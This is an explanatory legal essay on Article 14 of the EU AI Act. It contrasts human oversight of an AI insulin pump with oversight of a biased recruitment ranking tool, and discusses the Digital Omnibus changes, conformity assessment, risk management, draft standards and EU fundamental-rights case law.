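# Human oversight in the EU AI Act: product safety and fundamental rights

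## The AI Act's human oversight rule and who must apply it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These rights are set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and include privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. The rule builds on EU product-safety law, under which a product's operator is expected to notice a fault and step in.

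Article 14 applies the same wording to systems whose harms are easy for a human overseer to notice and to systems whose harms are not. Suppose the software in an infusion device sets a dose rate ten times higher than the prescription. The nurse sees the rate on the screen and stops the device before the patient is harmed. Now suppose a recruiter uses a tool that ranks job applicants and consistently scores women slightly lower than equally qualified men. The recruiter approves its shortlists one by one, and each contains good candidates, including some women, so no single list gives a reason to object. After a year, the employer has still interviewed fewer women than it would have with a fair tool.

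### High-risk systems and the roles around them

The nurse's device is high-risk because of product law. Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That legislation must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale. Section A of Annex I lists laws on products including medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Section B covers sectors such as aviation, cars and rail, where Article 14 does not apply directly. For these sectors, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the sector's own technical rules.

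The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It also added Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, for products whose own legislation already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when this applies. The oversight duty for some products may therefore end up partly or wholly in sectoral law.

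The recruiter's tool is high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment area covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can avoid the classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, including a tool that scores applicants from their personal data.

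Annexes I and III cover different dangers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in marked-up text that a "safety component" is now one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The AI inside a product is no longer high-risk if the product needs an outside check only for other reasons, such as radio interference. Annex I therefore covers systems only for reasons of physical safety. Annex III is mostly about people's access to jobs, money, schooling or legal status, but it also includes some safety cases, such as components that protect the gas and water supply.

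The Act assigns duties to organisations and businesses according to their role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as the hospital and the employer do here. A deployer can become a provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants could become a provider in this way.

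The overseer is the natural person to whom the deployer assigns oversight, such as the nurse or the recruiter. Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define this role. Its term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and other parties in the supply chain, but not the individual using the system. The Act places no duties on the overseer as such. It regulates the role only through requirements on what the provider builds and what the deployer arranges.

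### A market law with two aims

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article mentions AI. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, is the basis for a few rules on law enforcement. Marušić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* examines the consequences of relying on Article 114. In its first *Tobacco Advertising* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the EU can use Article 114 to prevent future obstacles to trade, if those obstacles are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. Article 114 cannot be the basis for a law that has a different real purpose and harmonises the market only incidentally. In recital 3 of the Act, the legislators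 therefore noted that some member states were already exploring national AI rules, and that diverging rules could fragment the market.

Under Article 1, the Act is accordingly meant to make the internal market work better and to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. It must also protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard. Marušić finds that the Act serves the market and in that sense has a strong legal basis. She also sees drawbacks, since the Act leans slightly towards safety over rights and turns questions of rights into technical procedures. The legal basis helps to explain the design of Article 14. If a system is to circulate freely in 27 countries, it makes sense to settle most of the requirements before sale, with the company that sells it.

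### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Omnibus left Article 14 alone, so the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page still has the wording of 2024.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Whether anyone then oversees the system, and how well, depends on the deployer.

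Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This aim matters particularly where such risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight therefore deals largely with this residual risk.

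Under paragraph 3, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build them into the system, such as an alarm that sounds at an unusual dose, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a ward rule that a second nurse confirms high doses. The provider identifies the measures in both cases, so an employer's oversight of its recruitment tool starts from measures chosen by a software company that may never see the employer's applicants.

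Paragraph 4 comes closest to a job description. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
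- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available tools and methods;
- (d) decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification.

Paragraph 2 names three protected interests, but paragraph 4 describes only one kind of overseer, someone who monitors a system, notices when something is wrong, and rejects an output or stops the machine. The nurse fits this description well, because they can detect an anomalous dose by comparing it with the prescription and end the danger by stopping the device. The recruiter has the same powers but much less occasion to use them, because a tool that consistently marks women down by a small amount shows no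 change in performance that would signal a dysfunction. The power to reverse an output "in any particular situation" is useful only if the overseer can tell which situations require it.

Article 14 does not mention groups, probably not by accident, since the drafters wrote about them elsewhere in the Act. When the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to look at whether a harm could disproportionately affect a particular group. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups of persons.

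Still, the wording does not rule out a different overseer. An employer could assign the task to an analyst who compares outcomes for men and women every month, and "monitor its operation" is broad enough to cover that work. Paragraph 3 could even support requiring such comparisons, since a system whose main risk is discrimination arguably needs measures that can reveal it. But this takes interpretation, and the list in paragraph 4 does not mention them.

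### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2), according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in line with its instructions (paragraph 1). Paragraph 3 preserves their other legal obligations and their freedom to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. Apart from the two-person check for remote biometric identification, the Act sets no number of overseers, no minimum time per case and no particular qualification.

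Article 4 of the Act used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the stricter competence requirement in Article 26(2).

Paragraph 5 concerns the organisation as a whole. The deployer must monitor the system's operation based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider of its findings. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market. It must also report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first. Under the Act, serious incidents include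 breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool can qualify, just as an overdose can.

The monitoring duty may be the more useful duty for the recruiter's employer, who can see all the shortlists together. But the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the provider's instructions do not mention comparing outcomes between groups, paragraph 5 does not clearly require the comparison. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

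### From human autonomy to risk

Human oversight did not begin as a safety measure. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea to the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, which did not yet use the term but called for systems whose decisions people could retrace. An independent expert group set up by the Commission gave a fuller account in guidelines published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). "Human agency and oversight" was the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, and the experts based it on "the principle of respect for human autonomy" (reproduced in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*).

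The guidelines were concerned with the autonomy of the system's user, whose self-determination the machine should not compromise. As Griesel and Matschak note, they also linked this autonomy to the right under EU data protection law not to be subject to purely automated decisions, which protects the person affected by the decision. The guidelines distinguished several degrees of oversight, from a human who can intervene in every decision to a human "in command", who oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and can decide on its use "in any particular situation". The command role would have suited the recruitment case. Article 14(4)(d) includes the ability to decide on use in a particular situation but not the oversight of wider effects.

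The Commission took up the guidelines in its 2020 White Paper, which gave examples of oversight. A human might validate an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system in operation and be able to disable it. Designers might also build in limits at which the system hands over to a person. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 then gave Article 14 largely its present form, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament and Council adjusted the details. For example, the proposal required overseers to "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations, which the 2024 Act changed to "properly". The final Act enables people to override outputs, but it does not generally require a human to validate a decision before it takes effect. Recital 27, which refers to the guidelines, still mentions personal autonomy,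 but Article 14 uses the word "autonomy" only once, to describe the system's autonomy.

### When the rule applies

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The recruiter's tool will therefore come under Article 14 eight months before the nurse's device.

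Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rule for longer because, under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of systems already on the market only if the design of those systems changes significantly after the relevant date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, that date used to be 2 August 2026 and now follows the postponed dates, which gives providers at least sixteen more months to bring systems to market under the old conditions. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption applies to the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market before the date, the provider may go on selling identical units afterwards. An employer could thus buy an unchanged ranking tool in 2029 without either party having obligations under Articles 14 and 26, although discrimination and data protection law would still apply.

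Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case". This deadline appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a system first sold to a city council in 2028 should not benefit from it, although the law firm Cooley presents it as the deadline for all public-authority systems. In its published answers, the European Commission also applies the deadline only to existing systems, but it gives the date as 31 December 2030, which in Article 111 is the deadline for the EU's own large-scale IT systems. A city council with an older recruitment tool made for the public sector therefore has until August 2030, while a private employer can keep its older tool outside the Act as long as the design stays the same.

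## How product-safety law uses human oversight

Once Article 14 applies, a provider will have to show before sale that people can oversee its system. The procedure for this comes from the New Legislative Framework, the common method for product law that the EU adopted in 2008 and uses for toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. Under this method, the maker first removes as much danger as it can through design. Human oversight then deals with some of the danger that remains.

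### From legal requirement to CE marking

The legislation contains only essential requirements, which describe a result and leave the technical means open. For high-risk AI, these are Articles 8 to 15. Article 14 is typical. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system but sets no limit on reaction time or the rate of missed errors that a provider could test against.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, is responsible for the work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the Act, submits it for reference in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits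 from a presumption of conformity under Article 40, so authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but must then argue from the Act's general wording. If suitable standards fail to appear, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption.

By autumn 2026 the set of AI standards was still incomplete. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, listed a standard on quality management as published and those on risk management and trustworthiness as under development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the development process for these standards with the Commission on 27 November.

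The next step is the conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems, without an outside body, in every area listed in Annex III except biometrics (points 2 to 8). The company that sells the recruiter's ranking tool will therefore check its own product. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the essential requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. The documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures, which the provider therefore both writes and checks.

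The rule is stricter for biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III). A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such checks.

AI in Annex I products is assessed under the procedure in the product's own legislation. An insulin pump must be assessed by a notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation, and the same assessment will cover Article 14. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let the maker avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. The Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) confirms this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the maker also follows standards or common specifications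 that cover all of the Act's essential requirements. For such products, whether an outsider examines the oversight measures may depend on whether there is a harmonised standard for those measures.

An outside body therefore assesses the nurse's device but not the recruiter's tool. Recital 125 explains that existing certifiers have their experience in product safety, and that systems like the recruiter's tool pose different kinds of risk. It limits the arrangement to an initial phase. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III as well, taking into account how well self-assessment protects health, safety and fundamental rights and whether enough notified bodies are available.

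After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system only digitally. The marking allows the system to circulate throughout the EU. By affixing it, the provider declares that the system complies, but the marking does not mean that an authority has approved the system.

Once a system is on the market, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. A presumption of conformity does not protect the provider from this. Under Article 82, they can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If someone substantially modifies the system, it needs a new conformity assessment.

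### The order of safeguards in Article 9

Most of what the provider must document about oversight comes from its risk management. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. An insulin overdose likely to kill is therefore a greater risk than an equally frequent one that causes a headache. This formula suits overdoses well, but legal scholars dispute whether it fits violations of rights.

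The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out a process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimates their size, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It also evaluates what it learns from systems already on the market. It then adopts measures against the risks it has found and, before sale, tests the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect minors or other vulnerable groups. A draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers this process in more detail.

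Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 contains almost the same list. It gives alarms as an example of a protective measure and expressly requires manufacturers to follow the list in order of priority. Article 9(5) of the AI Act doesn't use the word "priority", but it implies much the same order by reserving control measures for risks "that cannot be eliminated". Design changes come before warnings because a good design change works every time, without relying on someone to notice a warning, understand it and act.

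Once the measures are in place, the residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act sets no threshold and does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider will make it first, and a notified body or authority may disagree. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, links the Act's concept of risk to proportionality and to the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle from safety regulation, which allows a company to stop reducing a risk when further measures would cost far more than they achieve. Article 9 only partly matches this principle. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the Act does not mention cost here, but Article 9(3) limits the whole process to risks that the provider can "reasonably" address.

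Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A confusing dose display is clearly such a risk. The risk that a hospital has only one nurse for thirty pumps at night is harder to classify, because the hospital, not the provider, decides on staffing. The provider must still consider the training it can expect of deployers and the likely context of use, so it might design an alarm that also sounds at the nurses' station.

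### Oversight as a control for remaining risk

Article 14(2) directs human oversight "in particular" at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, therefore describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its Article 9 risk management process.

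The words "in particular" mean that oversight is not confined to these remaining risks. Paragraph 1 requires it for all high-risk systems, so a provider cannot omit it by claiming that its design has removed every risk. A provider must also remove faults where feasible rather than rely on the overseer to catch them, because Article 9(5) requires it to reduce risks through design first. Machinery law has long applied the same principle to emergency stops, which must back up other safeguards and may not replace them.

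A calculation with invented numbers shows how the safeguards combine. Suppose that an AI insulin pump without any protection would give a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 doses, or 100 times per million. The maker adds a hard cap, a maximum dose that the AI cannot exceed, and this removes 90% of the dangerous doses. Ten per million remain. The pump also sounds an alarm when a planned dose looks unusual, and the alarm and the nurse together catch 80% of those ten. Two dangerous doses per million then reach a patient:

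1/10,000 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 2/1,000,000

The ten per million are the risk that persists in the sense of Article 14(2), and the nurse's task is to reduce it. The two per million, together with the severity of the harm they would cause, are the residual risk that must be acceptable under Article 9(5).

Whether two dangerous doses per million is acceptable also depends on how many doses the pump gives. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes gives about 105,000 doses a year. On a ward with 20 such pumps in constant use, two per million means about four dangerous doses a year. There would be about 21 with the cap but no alarm or nurse, 42 with the alarm and nurse but no cap, and 210 with no protection at all. The cap alone prevents more dangerous doses than the alarm and nurse do without it, as one would expect from the order in Article 9(5).

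The nurses' 80% catch rate is the least certain figure in the calculation. The cap removes the largest overdoses, which are the easiest to notice, and the remaining ones look more like normal doses. If the maker measures the nurses' success on errors of every size, it will overestimate how many of the remaining errors they catch. If they catch only 40% of these, six dangerous doses per million reach patients, three times as many as planned.

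A non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, also uses a smart insulin pump as an example and suggests a way to test this. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode, for use only in test environments, in which the system deliberately proposes a wrong dose. The doctor has to recognise the error and enter the correct dose. Repeated tests could produce a figure like the 80%. However, people who know they are being tested may be more attentive than a nurse at the end of a night shift, and experiments on automation bias give further reason for caution.

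In AESIA's example, a doctor validates every dose before the patient receives it. The guide recommends validating actions in advance for high-risk systems in general, but acknowledges that this is often impossible when a system handles many actions. A pump that adjusts itself every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each patient, more than any ward can check, so the nurse has to rely on the alarm.

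### Conditions for the nurse's success

The nurse can catch an error only if it is visible. If the AI miscalculates, the planned dose will not match the prescription or the blood sugar reading on the screen. AESIA's guide opens with a harder case, in which a physical defect in the device makes the blood values wrong and the AI proposes a dose based on them. That dose matches the reading, so the doctor needs a second measurement, such as a finger-prick test, to discover the error.

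The nurse also needs enough time to react. Insulin takes minutes to start working and hours to wear off, so a nurse who responds to the alarm ten minutes late can often still prevent serious harm by giving the patient sugar. When a worker's hand is under an AI-controlled press, neither the worker nor a colleague at the stop button has that much time.

Stopping the system must leave the patient safe. A short break in insulin delivery usually does no harm, but a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For this device, the "safe state" in Article 14(4)(e) may have to be a low, fixed dose instead of a complete stop.

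Finally, the nurse must know what a correct dose is. The prescription and the target range for blood sugar do not depend on the AI, and most colleagues would agree on whether a dose is dangerous. The recruiter has plenty of time and can easily set a ranking aside, but has no comparable reference for judging whether an applicant should have scored 71 or 74.

### The draft standard on human oversight

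A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to turn Article 14 into more specific requirements. When AESIA and VDE wrote about the planned standard in the winter of 2025–26, it still covered logging and transparency as well as human oversight. Human oversight has since become a separate part. BSI, the British standards body, issued the draft on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to BSI, the standard is not specific to any sector and is primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would therefore apply to both the pump and the ranking tool.

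DIN, the German standards body, charges for the draft, but the table of contents in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. The main part begins with the integration of oversight into risk management, including risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The pump's alarm would presumably fall under alert-triggered intervention. Other headings cover testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state.

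Two further headings concern the limits of oversight. One covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently considered systems that act too fast for a person to stop. The other, "limitations on residual risk", is listed under the measures that deployers implement and may restrict how much danger a provider can leave to the hospital's own precautions. The headings do not show how strict any of the requirements are.

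No heading mentions discrimination, groups or fundamental rights. Of the three categories, retrospective review seems the most suitable for the recruiter's tool because it could include comparing results for men and women over a year of shortlists, though it could also mean only re-examining individual decisions. AESIA's guide does not particularly recommend oversight after the event for high-risk systems, since the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. That is a good reason to check individual decisions before they take effect, but groups can be compared only after many decisions.

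The public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and no result appears to be public yet. A positive result could lead to publication quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards that skips the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaves the comments for the next version. If the procedure covers this draft, a comment that the draft neglects harm to groups might not affect the first edition. If the Commission then cites that edition in the Official Journal, a recruitment provider that follows it would be presumed to conform to the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers.

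### What the Omnibus changed for AI inside products

The Omnibus has reduced the number of products to which Article 14 applies directly, partly by narrowing the definition of a "safety component". The old definition covered components with a "safety function" without explaining the term. Under the new one, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is protective, and according to recital 7, the provider determines this purpose.

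New provisions in Article 6 define "safety component" more precisely. AI is not a safety component if its only role is to help users, automate tasks, check quality or make a product faster, more efficient or more convenient, in ways that do not affect safety. Software that learns which screen layout each nurse prefers would normally fall outside the definition for this reason. However, any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. This includes the pump's dosing software, which is meant to treat diabetes rather than prevent accidents but could kill the patient if it malfunctioned. The provisions apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

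The other reason is that the legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission has to add matching requirements to it that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including Article 14, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards under the AI Act, so prEN 18229-3 may well be used for machines too.

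For products in general, the Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that make it easier to comply with the AI Act and product legislation together. The law firm Orrick expects companies will then need to follow only one set of standards (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but the amended Article 40(2) refers only to standards that "facilitate" joint compliance.

The new machinery rules may be narrower than Article 14 in two respects. First, they do not have to reflect Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. Factories will have to look to workplace-safety law for any similar duty. Second, under the text in the Official Journal, the Commission must add "health and safety requirements", whereas Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. The Commission must take the AI Act's objectives into account, so it could still include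 rights. This difference in scope matters little in practice for a press, which can injure workers but does not select or rank them.

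## Whether fundamental rights can be managed as product risks

Under Article 9, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, like the maker of an insulin pump, must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Engineers have long made this judgement about overdoses. If the residual risk is that the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, the provider must decide how much discrimination is acceptable, which courts do not normally ask. Legal scholars disagree about whether one law can combine product safety regulation with the protection of fundamental rights.

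### How courts test an interference with a right

A few Charter rights, such as the prohibition of torture, are absolute. The EU and its member states may limit most of the others, but only under the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. A law must provide for the limitation, and the limitation must leave the essence of the right intact. It must also serve an objective of general interest or protect other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate for that purpose. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from an Irish research centre, points out that proportionality alone does not justify a limitation, because the essence of the right must survive too.

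The Court of Justice applied these conditions in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and emails for six months to two years, so that the police could use them against serious crime. The Court found that this was a particularly serious interference with the rights to privacy and data protection. It did not violate the essence of these rights, because the companies did not store the content of the messages. The aim was legitimate, and the records could help to achieve it. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and put no adequate limits on the authorities' access. The Court held that this went beyond what was strictly necessary and declared the directive invalid.

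No public benefit can outweigh the essence of a right. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that legislation compromises the essence of the right to privacy if it gives public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications. The Court did not then weigh that access against national security.

The Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. As Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, the Court has held that people can rely directly on a few Charter rights, including the right to non-discrimination in Article 21. For most other Charter rights, this is still unclear. An applicant rejected by a private employer would usually rely on the national laws that implement the EU's equality directives. If a neutral criterion puts women at a particular disadvantage,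 the employer must show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. This test resembles the last steps under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

In *Kalliri* (2017), for example, a woman challenged a Greek rule that applicants to the police academy had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men. The Court of Justice accepted that the police must be able to do their work, but pointed out that some police work requires little physical strength, that fitness does not necessarily depend on height, and that the academy could test fitness directly. It left the final decision to the Greek court but said the rule did not appear necessary. A ranking tool that gives points for an unbroken career, which fewer women than men have, raises the same question of whether the criterion is necessary.

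### How accepting a residual risk differs

The EU legislator chose "acceptable" risk as the criterion, though it could have chosen a stricter one. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) presents this choice as favourable to innovation and attributes the Act's limited attention to rights to the fact that it is primarily product-safety regulation. A provider that accepts a risk weighs harm against other interests, as a court does, but makes a different kind of judgement.

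The most obvious difference is that the provider judges its own product, in most areas of Annex III without an outside check, and has a commercial interest in the result. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, criticises the Act for delegating critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. Gauci (2025), a practising lawyer in Malta, contrasts this in *The European Union's AI Settlement* with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires a company to consult the supervisory authority before going ahead if its assessment still shows a high risk to individuals after mitigation. Gauci also notes that the AI Act offers no procedure by which an individual's right can prevail over a system that has passed its technical audit.

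Individuals do lack such a procedure, but this criticism understates the power of authorities. Article 82 lets a market surveillance authority act even against a system that complies with the Act. The authority does not need a complaint, which matters in recruitment because rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool scored others and so seldom have a reason to sue. Authorities can also obtain evidence that an applicant could not, including, as Lewis and colleagues note, the system's code. A judgment against one employer binds only that employer, whereas a provider must take corrective action on every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

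Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whoever limits a right must justify the limitation. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* suggests that the AI Act may partly reverse this burden. Because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, measures that protect any right other than privacy may themselves have to be proportionate to the aim of letting AI systems circulate freely.

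Safety engineers also add up harms and offset them against each other. If a new pump design prevents ten overdoses a year and causes one, it is an improvement. Courts also consider numbers. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the interference was more serious because it affected almost everyone, and the public benefit of fighting crime counted in the directive's favour. But equality law limits offsetting. In *Barber* (1990), the Court of Justice held that each element of pay must be equal for men and women, so an employer cannot make up for a worse pension with a better bonus. Likewise, an employer could hardly defend the unlawful rejection of one woman by showing that its tool treats other women better than its recruiters did.

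A low probability of harm counts in a provider's favour when the provider assesses a product's risks, but it is no defence once a fundamental right has been violated. An applicant whom a tool rejects because of her sex has a claim even if the tool does this to only one applicant in 500. Courts do consider probability when they have to predict a violation. For example, a member state may not transfer an asylum seeker to another EU country if there is a real risk of inhuman treatment there, but a remote possibility would not stop the transfer.

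Risks to fundamental rights depend more on context than risks to safety do. A dose of insulin that is lethal for a given patient is lethal in every hospital, but a tool that rewards physical strength may be lawful for hiring furniture movers and unlawful for hiring office staff. The provider can restrict the tool's intended purpose to one type of job, but it will not know what each employer needs from its staff or what alternatives the employer has.

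### Three problems with the combination

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. In their view, combining the traditions can fail if the Act does not account for the structural differences between them. They examine the combination through three themes from research on law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence. They conclude that the Act's design creates practical and theoretical difficulties, which the EU will have to address while implementing the Act and in future legislation.

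The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. The Act's original proposal, for example, assumed that each system has a specific purpose, and legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. Methods for assessing risks to fundamental rights have fallen behind too. Lewis and colleagues describe the management of these risks as immature compared with that of health and safety risks. Companies preparing for the GDPR could draw on experience with an earlier directive that contained largely the same provisions. A maker of medical pumps already knows a procedure similar to Article 9's from the Medical Devices Regulation, but a company that sells recruitment software has no such experience. Lewis and colleagues see this as a reason for companies and authorities to develop the missing methods quickly. They do not conclude that the Act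 came too early.

The regulatory lens concerns how a legal category affects what regulators notice. Almada and Petit (2022) wrote of "a mismatch between means and ends" in an earlier working paper, *The EU AI Act*. Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe such a mismatch more fully in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys, although many high-risk systems are part of a bureaucratic process for making decisions about people.

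In the recruitment case, an inspector who regards the ranking tool as a product will check its accuracy, documentation and instructions. One who regards it as part of a hiring process will also ask who chose the criteria, whether recruiters ever depart from the ranking and how an applicant can challenge the result. The product inspection could find nothing wrong with a tool that an employer uses to apply an unjustified criterion. Kaminski and Selbst add that risk regulation tends to start from the assumption that a technology needs fixing so that people can use it, which makes people less likely to consider doing without it. The Act's prohibitions are an exception, though in their view a narrow one.

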